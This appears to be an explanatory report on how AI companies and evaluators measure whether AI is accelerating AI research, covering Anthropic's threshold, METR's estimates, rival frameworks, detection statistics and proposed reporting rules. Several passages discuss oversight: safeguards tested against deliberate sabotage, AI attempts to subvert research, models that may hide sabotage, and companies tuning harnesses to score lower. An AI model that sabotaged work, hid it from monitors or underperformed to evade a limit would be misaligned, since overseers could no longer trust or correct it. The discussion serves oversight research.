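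Whether progress counts as an explosion under such a rule depends heavily on the baseline. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* quotes an earlier wording of the current rule, which referred to compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the frontier rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. Doubling the earlier pace would take about 16 points a year, which the industry has almost managed since 2024, while doubling the later pace would take about 30. The current rule uses the fastest earlier progress as its baseline, which guards against mistaking a return to the pace of a previous good year for an explosion.

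### From a staff survey to a slope

Anthropic has also relied on employees' judgment rather than a trend. Most of its tests of autonomous research were saturated by February 2026, so it based its conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. The employees judged whether the model could easily do the job of an entry-level researcher.

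For some models, a ranking was enough to decide whether they met the research threshold. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the safety report that accompanied its release in June, Anthropic (2026) concluded that the model was below the threshold because it did worse than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. This is a good argument about whether a model could replace staff, since a weaker model presumably can't if a stronger one can't. But a ranking doesn't measure pace, which depends on how far apart successive models are and when they arrive. In the July card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic addressed both parts of the threshold, finding that the model was not close to substituting for its researchers and didn't cross the line for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration".

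Anthropic estimates the pace of progress by comparing the slope of recent scores on its internal version of the ECI with the slope of earlier ones. The table shows the estimates that Anthropic and METR made in 2026.

| Estimate | Pace compared with baseline |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report, August | Less than 2 |
| Anthropic's private risk report, as METR calculated it | 1.97 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 card, September | At least 1.5 |
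| Claude Haiku 5.5 card | About 1.7 |
| METR, slope of Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 |
| METR, overall judgement for October 2026 | About 2 (range 1.3–3) |

The figure for Opus 5.5 comes second-hand from the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. It is a lower bound, so it doesn't conflict with the higher estimates. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's 1.9 is higher than the Haiku card's 1.7 because METR included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. thezvi points out that someone with only the public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and no lasting change in the slope. The evidence for a faster trend therefore depends heavily on scores that outsiders can't normally see.

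The first two rows concern the same period. A pace of 1.97 is less than 2, but few readers of the public report would have guessed how close it was. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's opinion that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models hadn't.

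METR also sees reasons to doubt the index. It covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. However, automating more of the research could speed progress up further.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

A steeper slope alone doesn't show that an intelligence explosion is under way. The ECI frontier's pace nearly doubled in 2024, mainly because of reasoning models, which human researchers had developed. Under a rule based only on slope, that speedup would have counted as an explosion.

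METR excluded training compute as a cause and considered several others. Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted. METR estimates that AI causes about 80 per cent of the speed-up, but describes this estimate as very uncertain.

If the pace is 1.9 times the baseline, the acceleration is 0.9 times the baseline, of which AI accounts for 0.72. Without the other causes, the pace would be about 1.7 times the baseline, assuming the causes simply add up. A company can meet Anthropic's rule even if AI alone would not double the pace.

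It is hard to establish what would have happened without AI. In August, Anthropic was fairly confident that the speed-up of 2025 came mostly from other factors, but it regarded its models as a key factor in the faster trends that continued into 2026. If both Anthropic and METR are right, AI became the main cause while progress stayed fast. That is possible if the earlier advances lost their effect as AI became more useful. But someone who thinks those advances would have kept speeding up progress for another year could accept the same scores and attribute much less of the progress to AI.

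Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent figure, so readers can't examine how METR dealt with this problem. An experiment that took AI tools away from randomly chosen research teams would provide better evidence, but it would slow down a company that is racing its competitors.

### Reaching the threshold by forecast

Anthropic's position changed across three versions of its share prospectus in just over two weeks. On 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. By 10 November, it had decided that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

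According to the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, the model didn't meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". As Zinner notes, both statements can be true, since the card concerns one model and the filing concerns where the research is heading.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) had already concluded from METR's public findings that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. She works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. She relied on past progress, whereas Anthropic, which reached the same conclusion, says its determination doesn't rest on what it has observed from current models.

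A good reason to allow forecasts is that benchmark scores come after the research that produced them, so a rule that requires a clear trend will take effect late. But forecasts are harder for others to check. Anthropic hasn't told investors which models its forecast covers, how large an acceleration it predicts, or when it expects that acceleration, and METR lists forecasts of future models' scores among the material it couldn't publish.

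Anthropic's plans for this point mostly concern security and oversight. It intends to record critical AI development activity and use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems, a state it calls "eyes on everything". It also plans ambitious security research, systematic checks of whether its models behave as intended, and risk reports with external review. Zinner separates these plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone.

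Because most of these measures would also be useful at a pace of 1.7, acting a few months early would do much less harm than acting a few months late. This favors a lower trigger and less effort on deciding whether the true figure is 1.97 or 2.03. A rule that stopped research altogether would need stronger evidence, since a false alarm would do far more harm.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The other two leading companies measure different things. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "High" level for AI self-improvement. In the definition quoted by Chan and colleagues, a model reaches this level if its impact is like giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024.

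This threshold concerns help to individuals and doesn't mention the pace of progress. The OpenAI poll used almost the same comparison, and 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model. But that preference doesn't show how much faster the company improves its models, for the same reason that doubled productivity doesn't satisfy Anthropic's rule.

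The 2025 framework also has a "Critical" level, which does refer to pace. A company reaches it if it has a superhuman AI research scientist, or if for several months it makes generational improvements in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. The framework's example of a generational improvement is the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3. Measuring the time between models doesn't require points on an index, but somebody still has to judge whether a new step is as large as the one from o1 to o3.

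The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends high security for models that could significantly accelerate AI development, but it doesn't define "significantly" with a number. A vague rule is harder to evade on a technicality, but two honest reviewers could disagree about whether a given acceleration was significant. Both companies may have changed their wording since.

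| Company | What triggers the rule | What has to be measured |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Progress twice as fast, with AI a substantial cause | Slope of capability, and AI's contribution to it |
| OpenAI, "High" (2025) | Help equal to a mid-career engineer for every researcher | Value of AI to staff |
| OpenAI, "Critical" (2025) | A generation of progress in a fifth of the time | Size of a generation, and months |
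| Google DeepMind (2025) | Significant acceleration of AI development | Left open |

The same company could meet one of these rules but not another. If AI made every engineer twice as productive but experiments still limited the pace of progress, the company might reach OpenAI's "High" level but not Anthropic's threshold. If OpenAI and Anthropic also use different baselines, a regulator couldn't tell from their announcements which one was accelerating faster.

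### How soon a doubling would show

As an illustration, suppose the best model's true capability rises 15 index points a year, or 1.25 a month, and each model's measured score is typically 2 points too high or too low. The 2-point error is an assumption. A monitor raises an alarm when a score is 4 points above the old trend, twice the typical error.

If the pace doubles, capability rises 1.25 points a month faster than the old trend, so after 3.2 months it is 4 points above that trend. The table gives the same calculation for other speeds.

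| New pace | Extra points a month | Time to a 4-point lead | Progress by then, in months at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.6 | 6.4 months | 9.6 |
| 2 times | 1.25 | 3.2 months | 6.4 |
| 4 times | 3.75 | 1.1 months | 4.3 |
| 10 times | 11.25 | 11 days | 3.6 |

A faster acceleration can be detected sooner, but only if someone tests models often enough. Suppose the monitor tests one model every three months and a tenfold acceleration begins the day after a test. By the next test, the company will have made two and a half years of progress at the old pace. Monthly tests would reduce that to ten months.

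Testing more often also produces more false alarms. If errors follow a bell curve, a model will score 4 points too high about once in 44 tests. Over 12 monthly tests with no acceleration, the chance of at least one false alarm is about one in four. Requiring two high scores in a row would cut that chance to under 1 per cent, but it would delay every real alarm by at least another month.

Noticing that progress has sped up is much easier than establishing that it has doubled. After a full year at 1.9 times the old pace, the best model would score 1.5 points lower than it would after a true doubling, a difference smaller than the assumed error in a single score. METR's 95 per cent interval for the slope of Anthropic's index, from 1.5 to 2.8, shows the same difficulty with real data. If a legal duty began at exactly double the old pace, a company and its regulator would end up arguing about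 differences that neither could measure.

The example also assumes that the old trend is known exactly. In Ho and colleagues' simulations, a program had to estimate the trend, and more than a third of the time it found an acceleration that wasn't there.

### A limit on growth per period

In September 2026, Chan and colleagues suggested that governments consider setting conditions on continued AI development. One possible condition is a limit on how much capabilities can increase within a given time. Others are that safety measures are adequate and that a broader range of people have a say. The aim is to stop AI from advancing faster than society can respond, but Chan and colleagues don't propose a scale or a figure for the limit.

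Who breaks a limit on the pace of progress would depend on the units used to set it. In the earlier example, a model gained 15 index points every year, but its time horizon grew by 21 hours in the first year and 168 in the second. A limit of 100 extra hours a year would forbid only the second year's progress. A limit in index points would treat the two years alike, but then the law would depend on the assumption that equal numbers of points represent equal progress.

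The length of the period a limit covers also matters. A jump of 15 points in one month would satisfy a limit of 20 points a year but break a limit of 5 points a quarter, even though both limits allow 20 points over a full year.

A limit on a single number could also allow the kind of jump that worries people most. Suppose the limit is 5 points a quarter on an average of many benchmarks, and cybersecurity makes up a twentieth of the average. A new model gains 40 points in cybersecurity, more than two and a half years of progress at the usual pace, and improves nowhere else. The average rises by only 2 points, so the company may proceed. A model that gained 6 points in every subject, including law, translation and school mathematics, would break the limit.

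Separate limits for dangerous fields would catch the first model, and Epoch already publishes an index for cybersecurity. But some fields have few good tests, and a regulator would have to decide in advance which abilities to watch. This choice is more important because Chan and colleagues expect that an explosion might produce superhuman ability in narrow fields long before superhuman general ability.

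A limit would also give companies, which now publicise high scores, a reason to score badly. A developer close to the maximum might prefer a harness that made its model forget what it had learned. Such choices can change scores a lot, since changing two settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3's public games. Independent testers would need to look for the best result a model could achieve, which takes time and access.

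Chan and colleagues also warn that governments could abuse a badly designed limit by slowing every company except a favourite. They want regulators to consider closer oversight of data centres that run automated AI research, including ways to pause particular workloads. This would restrict the amount of research directly and wouldn't require a scale of capability, although officials would still need some reason to order a pause.

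### Fourteen measures in place of one

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes 14 metrics to be used together, because none tracks automation or its effects perfectly. The table groups them by what each mainly tracks, though several belong in more than one row.

| What they mainly track | Metrics |
|---|---|
| How much of AI R&D AI can do, or already does | Scores on AI R&D tests; trials comparing people, AI and mixed teams; staff surveys; how researchers spend their time; number of researchers and spread of their performance; how the company divides its computing power; computing's share of R&D spending |
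| Pace of AI progress | Yearly fall in the computing needed for a fixed level of performance |
| How well people oversee AI's work | Tests of whether safeguards catch deliberate sabotage; share of AI's output that has defects |
| How much oversight AI's work needs | Tests for misaligned behaviour; AI's part in high-stakes decisions; real attempts by AI to subvert research; lists of what AI may do without approval |

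Only one of the 14 is mainly about pace, though some of the others bear on it indirectly. Scores on research tests, for example, can show whether AI is improving faster at capabilities research than at safety research. Most of the 14 would help a company notice that AI was doing more of its research, or that people were losing track of what AI did, but they wouldn't show how fast the company's models were improving.

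The one direct measure of pace, the fall in the cost of reaching a set benchmark score, can record rapid progress even when AI can't do anything new. This would happen if the cost of reaching 50 per cent fell tenfold while the best score AI could achieve stayed at 75 per cent. The measure also doesn't show whether the savings came from AI's ideas, people's ideas or larger training runs.

Computing's share of spending is easy to calculate but ambiguous. Suppose a company spends $20 million on researchers and $80 million on computing, so computing's share is 80 per cent. If chip prices rise by half and nothing else changes, the share rises to 86 per cent. It might rise in the same way if AI had replaced some of the staff.

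The number of researchers can rise as automation advances, the opposite of what we might expect, because people become more valuable while AI still depends on them for a few essential tasks. A company could therefore keep hiring researchers until it no longer needed any.

Records of how researchers spend their time are also incomplete. Software can log that someone spent an hour reviewing an AI's code instead of three hours writing it, but not that the review was more tiring or that the person worked out the main idea while walking home. Staff may also object to having an AI monitor their screens.

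Incident counts are hardest to interpret when they fall. Fewer detected attempts at sabotage could mean that the models behave better or that they hide it better. Chan and colleagues therefore also propose tests in which researchers tell an AI to subvert the work and see whether the safeguards detect the attempt.

If efficiency improved much faster than before while the company's training runs stayed the same size, larger runs couldn't explain the speedup. If the company was also using more of its computing power to run AI researchers, and its staff had moved from writing code to reviewing it, AI would be a more likely cause. None of these facts is convincing alone, but a rise in chip prices or a hiring spree wouldn't produce all of them.

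The whole collection of metrics could mislead in one situation, where AI does nearly everything except choose the direction of research and that last human task holds back the pace. The metrics would then show a lot of automation but little acceleration. If AI later learned to choose directions well, progress might speed up dramatically while most of the metrics hardly moved. Most of them also record automation that has already happened, so a warning could come with little time left to respond.

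Helen Toner and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) also argue for better indicators. Their 2026 report draws on an expert workshop and describes where the participants agreed and disagreed. Many such disagreements are about the last few tasks to be automated. Someone who expects people to remain essential for choosing research directions can accept the same automation figures as someone who expects an explosion soon, so another coding benchmark would do little to settle their disagreement.

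### Who sees the measurements

Chan and colleagues propose that companies report standard indicators to governments and independent auditors. The reports could include the share of research contributions that AI produces and the rate at which algorithms become more efficient, which would help detect the start of an explosion. Companies could also report how they divide research spending between people, computing for experiments and computing to run AI researchers, to help judge whether an explosion is likely. Economists could use those figures to estimate the returns to research effort, which they now infer from papers and rough staff counts.

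Because some of this information is commercially sensitive, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* recommends confidential reporting, perhaps with governments publishing only industry totals. Those totals would hide an intelligence explosion inside one company if the others made no progress, so officials would need to see each company's figures.

Companies could also report selectively or use different definitions. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that independent evaluators test AI systems before companies use them internally, or work inside the companies as auditors or supervisors. They compare this with how American regulators oversee nuclear power and banks. The strictest duties would apply to companies whose systems are the best at AI research, or pass some threshold of research ability, so deciding whom to inspect would also require measuring that ability.

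METR's work at Anthropic is the closest existing example. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an earlier METR review of a different part of the August risk report, had weaker terms. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers expect different terms in future. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, KSL reports, but it depends on them for access.

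Anthropic has also committed to hosting embedded evaluators. According to ETV Bharat, its co-founder Sam McCandlish described this as separate from METR's assessment and said that reviewers with more access can form a clearer picture. How much the public learns depends on what the evaluators are allowed to publish. Confidential reporting to a government would partly address McCandlish's concern about helping other companies go faster.

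Companies can also rewrite their own voluntary thresholds. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects AI companies to change or work around a threshold when a model crosses it in a seemingly harmless way, and to act as if a threshold applied when a model is obviously dangerous. That might lead to sensible decisions, but outsiders couldn't use the written rule to predict them.

Current law requires much less than Chan and colleagues propose. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires each large developer to describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also contain reporting rules. Chan and colleagues find that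 existing frameworks either don't adequately cover the use of AI in internal research or don't specify which indicators companies must report. A company could therefore comply without reporting how fast its models are improving.

The public learned from the share prospectus that Anthropic had met its own threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. A developer that wasn't preparing to sell shares to the public would have had no prospectus to amend.
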